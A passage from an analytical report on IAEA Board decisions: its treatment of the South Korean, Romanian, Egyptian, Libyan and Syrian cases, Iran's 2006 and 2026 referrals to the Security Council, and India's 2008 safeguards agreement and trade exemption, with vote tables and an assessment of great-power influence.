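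He proposes a standard response in which the Board would treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the report said otherwise. The Board would also pass belated resolutions on South Korea and Egypt, praising their cooperation and informing the Security Council. For states that do not cooperate, he wants the Council to agree in advance on a general rule requiring them to suspend enrichment and plutonium separation. Goldschmidt (2008) adds a temporary protocol to give inspectors more authority in such cases. Agreeing on these measures beforehand would make it harder to spare a friendly state later, but the five permanent members would first have to accept a rule that might bind their own partners.

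Australia defended leniency during the South Korean debate, arguing that not every breach is non-compliance and that South Korea's experiments were small, brief and finished, with no sign of a wider programme. Peter Jenkins, a former British governor, observes that the cases the Board thought it necessary to refer involved concealment and grounds to suspect an interest in weapons. Findlay adds that an automatic rule would remove useful flexibility, and that the Director General could evade Goldschmidt's version by stating that a report did not concern non-compliance. He also thinks that reopening the two old cases would be like trying someone twice for the same offence.

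Small scale and full cooperation are good reasons not to punish a state, but weaker reasons for making no finding, because the Board already had a mild way to report a breach. The Board had reported Romania this way over 100 milligrams of plutonium, and Libya only eight months before the South Korean decision. Even Findlay, who opposes automatic referral, recommends informing the Security Council of all such cases.

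### Which cases are really alike

South Korea and Romania are the most similar cases. Both had made only tiny quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium, reported themselves and helped the inspectors. If anything, South Korea's record was worse, because it had enriched uranium and had previously turned inspectors away. Yet the Board reported Romania but not South Korea. The different outcomes are partly explained by the dispute over Iran, which had made "non-compliance" a far more damaging label by 2004. But Romania's government also wanted the exposure, while South Korea fought it with the support of a powerful ally. This comparison gives the best evidence in this section that political interests affected a decision.

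The South Korean and Egyptian cases were also fairly similar, and the Board treated them alike, although South Korea had more undeclared uranium and its enrichment work was more sensitive. Goldschmidt thinks the Board probably had the South Korean case in mind when it decided on Egypt, so favouring South Korea may have set a precedent that helped Egypt.

Libya and Syria both hid projects that could have led to a bomb, but Libya surrendered its programme, while Assad's government demolished the evidence and kept inspectors out. That difference justifies the Board's decision to inform the Security Council about Libya but ask it to deal with Syria. When a later Syrian government cooperated, the Board closed Syria's case too, with the consent of countries that had voted on opposite sides in 2011.

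## Iran's two referrals to the Security Council, 2006 and 2026

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006 and again in September 2026. The same comprehensive safeguards agreement applied throughout, and both times inspectors had found nuclear work that Iran had not declared. Russia and China voted for the 2006 referral, which led to four rounds of UN sanctions, but against the 2026 referral, which has so far led only to a meeting.

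### Breaches without a finding, 2003–2005

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed a uranium enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Building them in secret did not in itself break Iran's safeguards agreement, because the arrangements then in force required Iran to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there.

The breaches emerged when inspectors asked how Iran had learned to enrich uranium. Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it. It had tested centrifuges with some of this uranium at a workshop in Tehran, enriched small amounts with lasers and separated a little plutonium. In November 2003 ElBaradei reported that Iran had hidden its centrifuge programme for 18 years. He listed the breaches but said he had no evidence so far that the work was part of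 a weapons programme.

The United States wanted the Board to find Iran in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council at once, but the United Kingdom, France and Germany wanted to settle the matter inside the IAEA. Their foreign ministers had travelled to Tehran in October, where Iran promised to suspend enrichment and sign an additional protocol. On 26 November the Board adopted a resolution without a vote. It deplored Iran's "failures and breaches" but left out the word "non-compliance", a finding that would have obliged the Board to report Iran.

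On the evidence, this was much more serious than anything South Korea or Romania had done. The omission was a diplomatic choice that the United States opposed. Eight months after the invasion of Iraq, the Europeans wanted to show that negotiation could work, and many governments feared that a referral would become the pretext for another war.

The bargain collapsed in August 2005, when Iran rejected a European offer and restarted a plant at Isfahan that turns uranium concentrate into gas for centrifuges. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1. Venezuela voted against, and 12 members, including Russia and China, abstained. India, which was seeking a nuclear trade deal with the United States, voted in favour.

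In the resolution, the Board based its finding on the breaches described in ElBaradei's report of November 2003, which it had known about for 22 months. The restart at Isfahan, which prompted the vote, took place under IAEA monitoring and did not violate the safeguards agreement. The old breaches still justified the finding, even though the Board had chosen to wait. But the breakdown of the talks determined when the Board acted, so Iran could fairly complain that it was being punished for ending a voluntary suspension.

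### Why Russia and China let the 2006 referral pass

The September resolution postponed the report to the Security Council. In January 2006 Iran removed IAEA seals at Natanz to resume enrichment research. On 30 January the foreign ministers of the five permanent members and Germany met in London and agreed on a compromise. The Board would report Iran immediately, but the Council would take no action until ElBaradei reported to the Board again in March.

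The Board approved the referral on 4 February 2006 by 27 votes to 3, with five abstentions. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against it. Egypt voted in favour after the sponsors accepted a reference to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States had resisted this wording because it alluded to Israel.

Russia had commercial reasons to protect Iran, where it was building a power reactor at Bushehr under a contract worth around a billion dollars. But it had offered to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil, and Iran undercut the offer by restarting its own enrichment work. China bought a lot of Iranian oil, but it valued its relations with the United States and was reluctant to oppose the other four permanent members alone. Russia's vote was consistent with its position on North Korea three years earlier, when it had called a referral premature because there had been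 no direct talks, whereas the Europeans had been negotiating with Iran for more than two years.

The 2006 referral also did not commit Russia or China to sanctions. Both kept their vetoes in the Security Council and used them to bargain over later steps. In July 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran refused, and in December the Council imposed limited sanctions that allowed Russia's work at Bushehr to continue. Russia and China voted for those sanctions and for further rounds in 2007, 2008 and 2010.

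### The 2015 deal and the American withdrawal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit enrichment and accept wider inspections in return for relief from sanctions. That December the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated programme of research relevant to nuclear weapons until the end of 2003, and that some work had continued until 2009. The Board then closed its inquiry into weapons research without a vote, although Iran had not answered every question. Governments on all sides wanted the deal to take effect, and this probably mattered more to them than a full account of Iran's past work.

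President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons.

### Uranium at undeclared sites

The dispute that led to the 2026 referral began in early 2018, when Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took an archive of documents about Iran's past weapons research. Israel's intelligence helped direct the IAEA to places it had never inspected, and from 2019 the agency found particles of processed uranium in samples from several of them.

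The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a full assessment requested by the Board, concluded that Iran had never given a technically credible explanation for undeclared material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency judged that the three sites had been part of a structured, undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

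Iran suggested that saboteurs had planted the uranium, which is possible, but it produced little to support this. It also argued that the Board had settled questions about this period in 2015. That argument is weak, because the Board closed an inquiry into weapons research but did not release Iran from its duty to account for nuclear material, and inspectors found the traces after that decision. Israel's role resembles the American one in North Korea, since in both cases a hostile government told inspectors where to look but the agency collected the samples itself.

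Between 2020 and 2026 the Board passed nine resolutions on Iran:

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | Main decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2020 | 25 | 2 | 7 | Called for access to two sites |
| 8 June 2022 | 30 | 2 | 3 | Called on Iran to explain the uranium traces |
| 17 November 2022 | 26 | 2 | 5 | Declared an explanation essential and urgent |
| 5 June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Repeated the demand |
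| 21 November 2024 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Requested a full assessment |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demanded information on enriched uranium and bombed sites |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Repeated the demands but did not refer Iran |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

If a row totals less than 35, some members did not vote. In September 2026 one member could not vote because it had not paid its contributions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*.

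Support for the resolutions fell by more than a third between June 2022 and November 2024. But half the elected seats are refilled every autumn, so some of the decline comes from new members rather than governments changing their minds. The last three votes are easier to compare because the Board had the same members for all of them. Between November 2025 and September 2026, the sponsors gained four votes, abstentions fell by four, and opposition stayed at three. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran again in the meantime, so the war did not reduce the sponsors' support overall. It may even have helped them, because Iran was retaliating against American targets in other countries, including Jordan, which sat on the Board.

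### The finding and the strikes of June 2025

The resolution of 12 June 2025 declared that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over the undeclared sites amounted to non-compliance. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it (Murphy, 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*). Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The United States joined on 22 June and struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

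The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 for what it had done before the strikes, so the strikes cannot excuse that non-compliance. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) mistakenly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites. A Board resolution adopted in June 2026 cites the finding of 12 June 2025, and Murphy, the Associated Press and the four sponsors all give 2025.

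Iran treats the one-day gap between the resolution and Israel's attack as evidence that the Board helped prepare for it, and has directed some of its anger at Grossi personally. The timing looks bad, particularly because the United States sponsored the resolution and was bombing Iran ten days later. But an air campaign on this scale takes far longer to prepare than a Board resolution, and a non-compliance finding gives nobody a legal right to use force. Grossi also said within days that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. The resolution might have helped Israel defend its decision to attack, but there is no good evidence that Israel needed it.

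The European sponsors had another reason to act in mid-2025. Their power to restore UN sanctions under the 2015 deal was due to expire in October, and a formal finding strengthened their case for using it.

### How inspections stopped

Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. By the agency's measure, this is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. Murphy reported that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms survive at one site. The agency does not know what happened to the rest.

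Inspectors have never entered a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told the agency about shortly before the war. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, reported that they were due to visit on the day the strikes began and had to cancel. In November 2026 they were still waiting to enter, and the agency said it was increasingly concerned about the plant.

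Iran passed a law in July 2025 that suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. By November, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025), inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones.

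The four Western governments then proposed the resolution of 20 November 2025. Russia objected that Grossi's report contained no request to the Board for new instructions or emergency action (Russia, 2025). The Board adopted the resolution anyway, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement in response (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). This time the critics had a reasonable point about tactics, because the resolution gave Iran an excuse to abandon an arrangement that had restored some inspections. The sponsors could answer that two months of the arrangement had produced no access to the uranium that worried them most.

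The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In March Grossi told the Board that enough radiation could be released to require the evacuation of large areas (IAEA, 2026). By June there was a fragile ceasefire, and the United States and Iran signed an interim memorandum. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reported that Grossi expected access to the enrichment sites under its terms. But inspectors did not enter any Iranian nuclear facility during the reporting period before the Board's September meeting. In the week of the referral the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers.

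### Sanctions return before the referral

When the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, it opened the way to sanctions. When it did so again in 2026, the sanctions had already been restored through a procedure that did not involve the Board.

Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal, had suspended the old sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto such a resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

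The United Kingdom, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025. On 26 September the Council rejected a proposal by Russia and China to delay the sanctions (Amiri, Liechtenstein and Lederer, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects Russia and China's resolution to delay sanctions*). The sanctions returned that weekend.

Iran, Russia and China do not accept that UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025. They argue that the three European states had no right to use the procedure for restoring sanctions because they had broken their own commitments under the nuclear deal. They also say that Resolution 2231, and with it the Council's authority over the matter, expired on 18 October 2025. Iran's ambassador made this argument to the Council that December (UN News, 2025). The expiry date is genuine, but it supports their case only if the European notification was invalid. A valid notification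 would have replaced the terms of the deal with the older sanctions resolutions three weeks before the expiry date.

### What the Board said about the attacks

The Board adopted no resolution condemning the strikes on Iran in 2025 or 2026. The four sponsors of the September 2026 referral did not mention the strikes in the statement introducing it, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*. They had come slightly closer in a June statement of the same title, where they said Iran's cooperation fell short "even considering the extenuating circumstances it faces". They did not specify those circumstances or say that one of the four governments had helped create them.

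Grossi has been more direct, telling the Board in June 2026 that he had described the conflict's "detrimental effect on the nuclear safeguards regime" to governments (IAEA (2026)). Iran still complains that the agency acknowledges the disruption without naming the attacks as its main cause, as Xinhua reported in November.

The Board's silence has a legal defence. Its job is to decide whether states are keeping their safeguards agreements, and neither the United States nor Israel broke such an agreement by bombing Iran. The Security Council is responsible for judging the use of force, and the United States has a veto there. But the Board is free to comment on attacks that disrupt inspections, and it has condemned military action at nuclear sites elsewhere.

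Great-power influence explains the silence better. At the General Conference in September 2025, Iran proposed a resolution against attacks on nuclear facilities under safeguards, with support from Russia, China and others, but withdrew it before a vote. Western diplomats said that the United States, the agency's largest contributor, had lobbied heavily against the resolution and had raised the possibility of cutting its funding for the agency. The resolution might have failed anyway, but the episode is one of the clearest recent examples of a great power using money to influence what the IAEA's member states say.

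### The sponsors' case

Western governments argue that the Board made its finding before the bombing, after Iran had failed for more than six years to explain the uranium at undeclared sites. The Board then put off its report to the Security Council at five meetings in the hope that Iran would cooperate. The sponsors said in September that safeguards obligations are "not optional".

Their second point is the present danger. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is compact and easy to move, and inspectors would normally check it frequently. In November 2026 the four governments told the Board that the agency had lost track of the stock for a year and a half. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported their claim that Grossi saw "no current technical reason" why inspectors could not return to the damaged sites.

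The referral depended on more than American votes. Besides the four sponsors, 13 governments put their names to the text, including Argentina, Chile, Japan and Peru. Many of the 13 are American allies, which may have influenced them. But the resolution was narrow. It asked Grossi to send the Council the new text, two earlier resolutions and his latest report, and it supported a diplomatic settlement, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

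### The case of Iran, Russia and China

Iran's best argument is that the United States bombed inspected Iranian facilities and then voted to report Iran for the lack of inspections. Israel, the other attacker, has never joined the NPT. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, accused the attackers of disrupting verification and then using "that very disruption as a pretext" for a resolution. Unlike a court, the IAEA has no rule against a party to a dispute judging it, and the United States both drafted the referral and voted on it.

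Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, also told the Board in September 2026 that safe access to the sites was "materially impossible". The phrase echoes a rule of international law that excuses a state from an obligation when an event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to perform. Tunnels have collapsed, and the United States has continued to threaten the sites. Anything Iran tells inspectors about its uranium could also help an enemy choose targets. Iran raised this concern after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, as Liechtenstein reported.

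Russia and China said in a joint statement with Iran that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical question. At the United Nations, China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

The claim about the legal basis is the weakest part of their case, because the Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance that it has found. The claim of impossibility is stronger, but impossibility excuses a state only from the duties it cannot perform, and only for as long as it cannot perform them. It could cover the inspection of a collapsed tunnel, or a visit during an air raid. It does not explain why Iran has given the agency no written account of its enriched uranium, or why it delayed visits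 to undamaged facilities. Najafi said that Iran had not suspended its obligations, but this is hard to reconcile with Iran's law suspending cooperation.

Iran more likely withheld the account because it feared the information would reach an attacker than because providing it was physically impossible. That fear is a serious practical reason, and any government in Iran's position would probably hesitate. But the safeguards agreement contains no exception for it, and accepting one would allow every state under threat to hide its nuclear material.

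Iran's conduct therefore justified both the finding and the report to the Council. The interests of powerful states had more influence on the rest of the Board's response, including its willingness to postpone the report while talks seemed possible and its failure to criticise the attacks. A Board free of that influence could have reported Iran and condemned the bombing at the same meeting.

### The referral reaches New York

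Russia and China supported the 2006 referral but have opposed the Board's resolutions on Iran since 2020. Russia now has closer military ties with Iran, which supplied drones for Russia's war in Ukraine, and China buys most of Iran's oil exports. These interests help explain why both countries protect Iran. But they voted against the Board's resolution in June 2020, before Russia used Iranian drones in Ukraine and before the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear plants. The United States had already withdrawn from the nuclear deal in 2018. Its withdrawal ended the cooperation among the permanent members that had made the earlier sanctions possible and gave Russia and China a reasonable argument for blaming Washington.

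Opposition from Russia and China had already partly disabled the restored sanctions. In September 2026, the Council committee meant to supervise them had no chair and no panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On 17 September, eight days after the Board's vote, the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the draft, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported. The panel had not begun work, and without the extension its mandate would expire on 26 September.

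Neither country can stop the Council from discussing Iran, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In June 2026 they tried to block a meeting and lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to a United Nations record. The Council met on the IAEA's referral on 27 October. Grossi asked Iran for immediate access and called it a legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Russia disputed the legality of the meeting, and Iran accused the Western members of a double standard for ignoring the attacks, according to *Iran censures UN Security Council double standard on nuclear inspections* (2026), a report by Iran's state-run Press TV. As of early December, there were no reports that the Council had adopted any measure in response to the referral.

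The 2026 referral has not restored inspections. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in late September that his country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. Iran promised to resume full safeguards when "legal and actual conditions permit".

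The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" when the Board met on 19 November. Grossi reported that in the previous quarter the agency had inspected only the Bushehr power plant, which was undamaged and uses Russian fuel. Seventeen months after the first strikes, the agency still could not say how much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium had survived.

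## India's 2008 safeguards agreement and trade exemption

India has nuclear weapons but has never joined the NPT, and before 2008 the IAEA inspected only a few Indian facilities under item-specific agreements. Most foreign suppliers refused to sell India reactors or fuel. On 1 August 2008 the Board approved a new safeguards agreement for India. Five weeks later the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a group of exporting states separate from the IAEA, exempted India from its main rule. No other country has received such an exemption. India voted twice against Iran on the Board while the United States was arranging the exemption.

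### The rule that shut India out

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, exporting countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). In 1992 its members agreed to sell nuclear goods to a non-weapon state only if IAEA safeguards covered all of that state's nuclear activities. India counts as a non-weapon state under the NPT because it first tested after the treaty's cut-off date. To qualify for these sales, India would have had to open its weapons programme to inspection, which in practice meant giving the programme up.

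The NSG's guidelines are political commitments, not a treaty. But the group decides by consensus, so in 2008 any one of its 45 members could have kept the rule in place.

### The bargain of July 2005

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a deal. Bush would ask Congress to change American law and would "work with friends and allies to adjust international regimes" (U.S. *Senate Report 109-288*). Singh would separate India's civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civil ones under IAEA safeguards. He also promised to accept an additional protocol for them and to continue India's halt to nuclear testing.

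India alone decided which facilities were civil. It set out its choices in March 2006 in the Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006). By 2014 it would offer for inspection 14 of the 22 power reactors that it was running or building. Only eight of these, all Indian-built and of 220 megawatts each, were real additions. Inspectors already covered four of the others, and the remaining two were Russian-supplied reactors under construction, which came with safeguards anyway. Even so, the plan would raise the inspected share of generating capacity from 19 to 65 per cent.

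The other eight power reactors stayed outside safeguards, as did two fast breeder reactors at Kalpakkam, a type that can produce more plutonium than it consumes. India could also keep a facility off the list simply because it stood inside a larger military complex. According to the ministry, the two governments had agreed that "the purpose was not to constrain India's strategic programme".

American law still prohibited most nuclear exports to a country without full safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains that the Hyde Act, which Bush signed on 18 December 2006, let the president waive this and other requirements for India. He could do so only after India had concluded a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and the NSG had agreed by consensus to an exemption. The American trade deal therefore required the Board to approve India's safeguards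 agreement.

### An agreement that India fills in

The Board approved the text of the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), known by its document number, INFCIRC/754. It follows the older item-specific model, but as an umbrella agreement it lets India add facilities over time without negotiating a new agreement for each one.

Under paragraph 14, India adds a facility by notifying the agency "on the basis of its sole determination". The annex for listing facilities was empty when the Board voted. India did not have to file even a general declaration of its civil sites until it decided that conditions were right, which in practice meant after the NSG had acted. Kimball, McGoldrick and Scheinman (2008) pointed out this delay in a critical memo, *IAEA-Indian Nuclear Safeguards Agreement*, written two days before the Board met.

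Like India, the five weapon states choose which facilities to offer for safeguards, but India's agreement is stricter about withdrawal. The weapon states may withdraw material from safeguards, while the stated purpose of India's agreement is to prevent the withdrawal of safeguarded material from civil use "at any time". If a listed reactor produces plutonium, the plutonium stays under safeguards, and so does any material that India later makes with it.

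Paragraph 11 applies safeguards to an unlisted plant only while it is handling safeguarded material. India planned to use this approach at its Tarapur reprocessing plant, where inspectors would be present only for campaigns involving safeguarded fuel. Paragraph 5 protects the military programme by forbidding inspectors to interfere with anything India has developed independently "for its own purposes".

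The most disputed clause is in the preamble, where India reserves the right to take "corrective measures" to keep its civil reactors running if foreign fuel supplies stop. The agreement does not define these measures. India wanted the clause because the United States had cut off fuel for the Tarapur reactors after the 1974 test. Critics feared that if India tested again and lost its suppliers, it would cite the clause to take reactors out of safeguards.

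ElBaradei told the Board that safeguards could end only under the agreement's termination provisions, which were the same as in other agreements of this type, and that the preamble only gave context. This is the more natural reading, since a preamble does not normally create rights that the operative paragraphs leave out. But ElBaradei also accepted India's view that the agreement "should be read as an integral whole", and an Indian government in a fuel crisis could cite that phrase to argue otherwise. India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, so nobody has had to settle the question.

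### Why the sceptics did not force a vote

Pakistan at first campaigned against the agreement. In a letter of 18 July 2008 to more than 60 governments, it warned that giving India more access to nuclear fuel could speed up the arms race between the two countries, according to CBS News' *Pakistan Warns Of Nuclear Arms Race*. It objected that the text recognised India's plans for breeder reactors but left those reactors uninspected, and that the conditions for ending safeguards were unclear. Varadarajan (2008), who covered the negotiations for the Indian newspaper The Hindu, noted that Pakistan complained the agreement would set a precedent for other states with nuclear weapons outside the NPT, but also asked for the same model to be available to them.

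Pakistan was on the Board and could have called a vote. On 30 July its ambassador, Shahbaz, promised his American counterpart, Gregory Schulte, that Pakistan would not. U.S. Mission UNVIE's *IAEA/Board* (2008), a leaked cable from the American mission in Vienna, records the conversation. Shahbaz referred to an understanding between the two governments and said "a deal is a deal". He did not know its details but expected Pakistan to receive terms similar to India's. Schulte replied that the arrangement was for India only. At the meeting two days later, Pakistan called the decision historic and asked the Board to apply the precedent equally in future.

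Austria, Ireland and Switzerland objected most strongly. Austria's ambassador called the text "an empty shell" and said he was joining the consensus only out of respect for ElBaradei and his staff, Varadarajan (2008) reported from Vienna in *IAEA says yes, but NSG members serve notice to India*. Ireland said it would have abstained in a vote. Varadarajan wrote that a majority of members expressed reservations of some kind, while U.S. Mission UNVIE (2008), in *IAEA/India*, counted ten states with broader doubts about the agreement and described most speakers as supportive. The two accounts are compatible, because many governments welcomed the inspections and then urged India to join the NPT.

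The sceptics had little to gain from a vote because they were far short of a majority. Their legal case was also weak, since India had no obligation to accept any inspection of these reactors and the Board would lose the inspections if it refused the agreement. ElBaradei made this argument just before the decision. The United States had also lobbied hard, in coordination with India. Most importantly, the sceptics could wait, because they would meet again within weeks in the NSG, where each of them had a veto.

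### Persuading the last four

The NSG met on 21 and 22 August without reaching agreement. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland made a joint opening statement, which Varadarajan (2008) later published in *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'*. The six wanted trade to stop if India tested again, and they wanted to exclude equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. India insisted on an exemption without such conditions. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that, before the next session, the US ambassador in New Delhi called in the envoys of the six and complained that India felt betrayed.

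The second meeting opened on 4 September and ran into a third day. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement repeating that India would maintain its halt to nuclear testing and would not use nuclear weapons first. Norway, the Netherlands and others proposed mentioning the statement in the exemption, according to Varadarajan (2008). India eventually accepted a sentence that made its commitments the basis of the decision.

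By late that night Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were still objecting, and China said it needed instructions from Beijing. An Indian official told Varadarajan (*NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation*, 2008) that the four would remain a problem as long as they stayed together, but that none wanted to be the "last man standing". The United States and India therefore pressed each country separately. China gave way first and New Zealand last. A European diplomat said his country and several others had been "leaned on at the highest levels". US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice lobbied foreign officials by telephone throughout the meeting.

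In return, members assured the holdouts that none currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment, and that each would consider India's conduct before approving exports. Austria attributed its change of position to India's formal pledge on testing, according to China Daily's *Nuclear supplier countries approve US-India deal* (2008), though Mukherjee had only restated existing policy in that pledge.

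The exemption also has no automatic penalty for a nuclear test and requires only consultations. New Zealand declared that it would regard the exemption as void if India tested, and Japan and Ireland took similar positions. However, the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* points out that a single member could stop the group from cutting off trade, because the group decides by consensus. The holdouts could have used the same rule to block the exemption.

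Congress approved the bilateral agreement within a month, after party leaders skipped the 30-day wait that the Hyde Act required. The vote was 298 to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. India's safeguards agreement entered into force on 11 May 2009.

### India's votes against Iran

India has a designated seat, so it was on the Board when Iran's case came to a vote in September 2005, two months after the Bush–Singh statement. American officials told Rediff, an Indian news site, that they had arranged a meeting between the two leaders on 13 September so that Bush could stress the importance of Iran. They denied using the nuclear deal as leverage but warned that Congress might reject it.

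On 24 September 2005 India voted to find Iran in non-compliance, but its statement that day described the finding as "not justified" (Indian Embassy, *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue*, 2005). India said it supported the resolution, which postponed a referral, because this left more time for diplomacy. It could have expressed its doubts by abstaining, as Russia and China did.

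Nine days later an Indian foreign ministry official, Hamid Ali Rao, discussed the vote with American diplomats while they were planning how to win over the NSG. "We have to be reassured about what we'll get for these decisions," he said, according to U.S. Embassy New Delhi's *Initial Indian Outreach to the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2005). The remark shows that at least one official expected something in return, though it does not prove that the two governments had agreed on a trade.

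The American ambassador, David Mulford, publicly linked the nuclear deal to India's vote on Iran in January 2006, shortly before the vote on referring Iran to the Security Council. If India did not vote against Iran, he said in an interview, "I think the initiative will die in the Congress" (Rediff, *Vote against Tehran or N-deal will die*). India's Ministry of External Affairs replied that India would use its own judgement and categorically rejected any link (*Statement by Ministry of External Affairs Spokesperson*, 2006). The foreign secretary summoned Mulford, who expressed regret. On 4 February India voted for the referral, although it had opposed one in September.

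Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official for non-proliferation during both votes, went further at a seminar in New Delhi in February 2007. Varadarajan (2007), who was in the room, quotes him in *More on Rademaker, India and Iran* as saying, "I am the first person to admit that the votes were coerced." Mulford disowned the remark, and Robert Blackwill, a former ambassador, said Rademaker had been misquoted. Varadarajan answered that Rademaker had never complained of being misquoted. Rademaker had not belonged to the small circle that negotiated the deal. By then he worked for a lobbying firm employed by the Indian government, so he had a reason to flatter his client, which makes the admission more credible.

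India may have had its own motives. K. Subrahmanyam, an influential strategist who advised Singh's office, argued that pressure on Iran would expose its dealings with A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. An American embassy cable, published by Scoop as *Indian Government Aggressively Defending Its Vote On Iran*, reported his argument and India's insistence that the nuclear agreement had not influenced its vote. That denial is hard to believe, because India voted for a finding it had just called unjustified and two American officials connected its votes with the deal. Still, "coerced" is too strong a word, because India could have abstained and accepted the loss of the deal.

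Both resolutions would have passed without India's votes, by 21 to 1 and 26 to 3. India's votes helped the United States by showing that a leading developing country agreed with the West. They are among the best-documented examples of a great power influencing a Board member's vote, even though Iran's hidden enrichment work justified the finding.

### More inspections at the price of a rule

In a London speech a week before the Board met, Schulte argued that the agreement moved India towards the "nonproliferation mainstream". India had not been caught selling weapons technology, and it had tightened its export controls. Thirty years of isolation had not persuaded it to disarm, and there was little reason to think another thirty would. Under the agreement, inspectors would enter eight more reactors and any that India imported.

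But inspecting civil reactors has limited value in a country that openly makes weapons elsewhere, for the same reason as in the weapon states. India had no need to divert plutonium from an inspected reactor when it had eight uninspected ones. The agreement may have helped its weapons programme. India has little uranium, and once it could import fuel for its inspected reactors, it could reserve more domestic uranium for the uninspected ones. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had already stopped producing material for weapons, and the suppliers could have asked India to do the same. India promised only to help negotiate a treaty banning such production.

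The exemption also names India instead of setting conditions that any state could meet. Pakistan had asked for general criteria. It would probably have failed a fair test in 2008, since Khan's network had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. This difference in conduct is a good reason to treat the two countries differently. But general criteria would have let Pakistan qualify later by improving its record, an incentive that an exemption for India alone does not give other countries.

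The Board followed its rules when it approved India's safeguards agreement. Agreements of this type were open to any state outside the NPT, and ElBaradei told Pakistan that it could have an umbrella agreement too. India's special treatment came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where strategic and commercial interests mattered more. The United States wanted India as a partner, largely to balance China, and France and Russia wanted to sell reactors.

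### What followed, up to 2026

India gradually filled in the empty annex and had placed all 14 promised reactors under safeguards by the end of 2014. Its additional protocol, which entered into force in July 2014, is much weaker than the model that other countries adopt. It mainly requires India to report nuclear exports and gives inspectors no right to visit undeclared places, so it cannot help them look for secret work. Such a right would have meant little in India because its military facilities are lawfully closed to inspectors.

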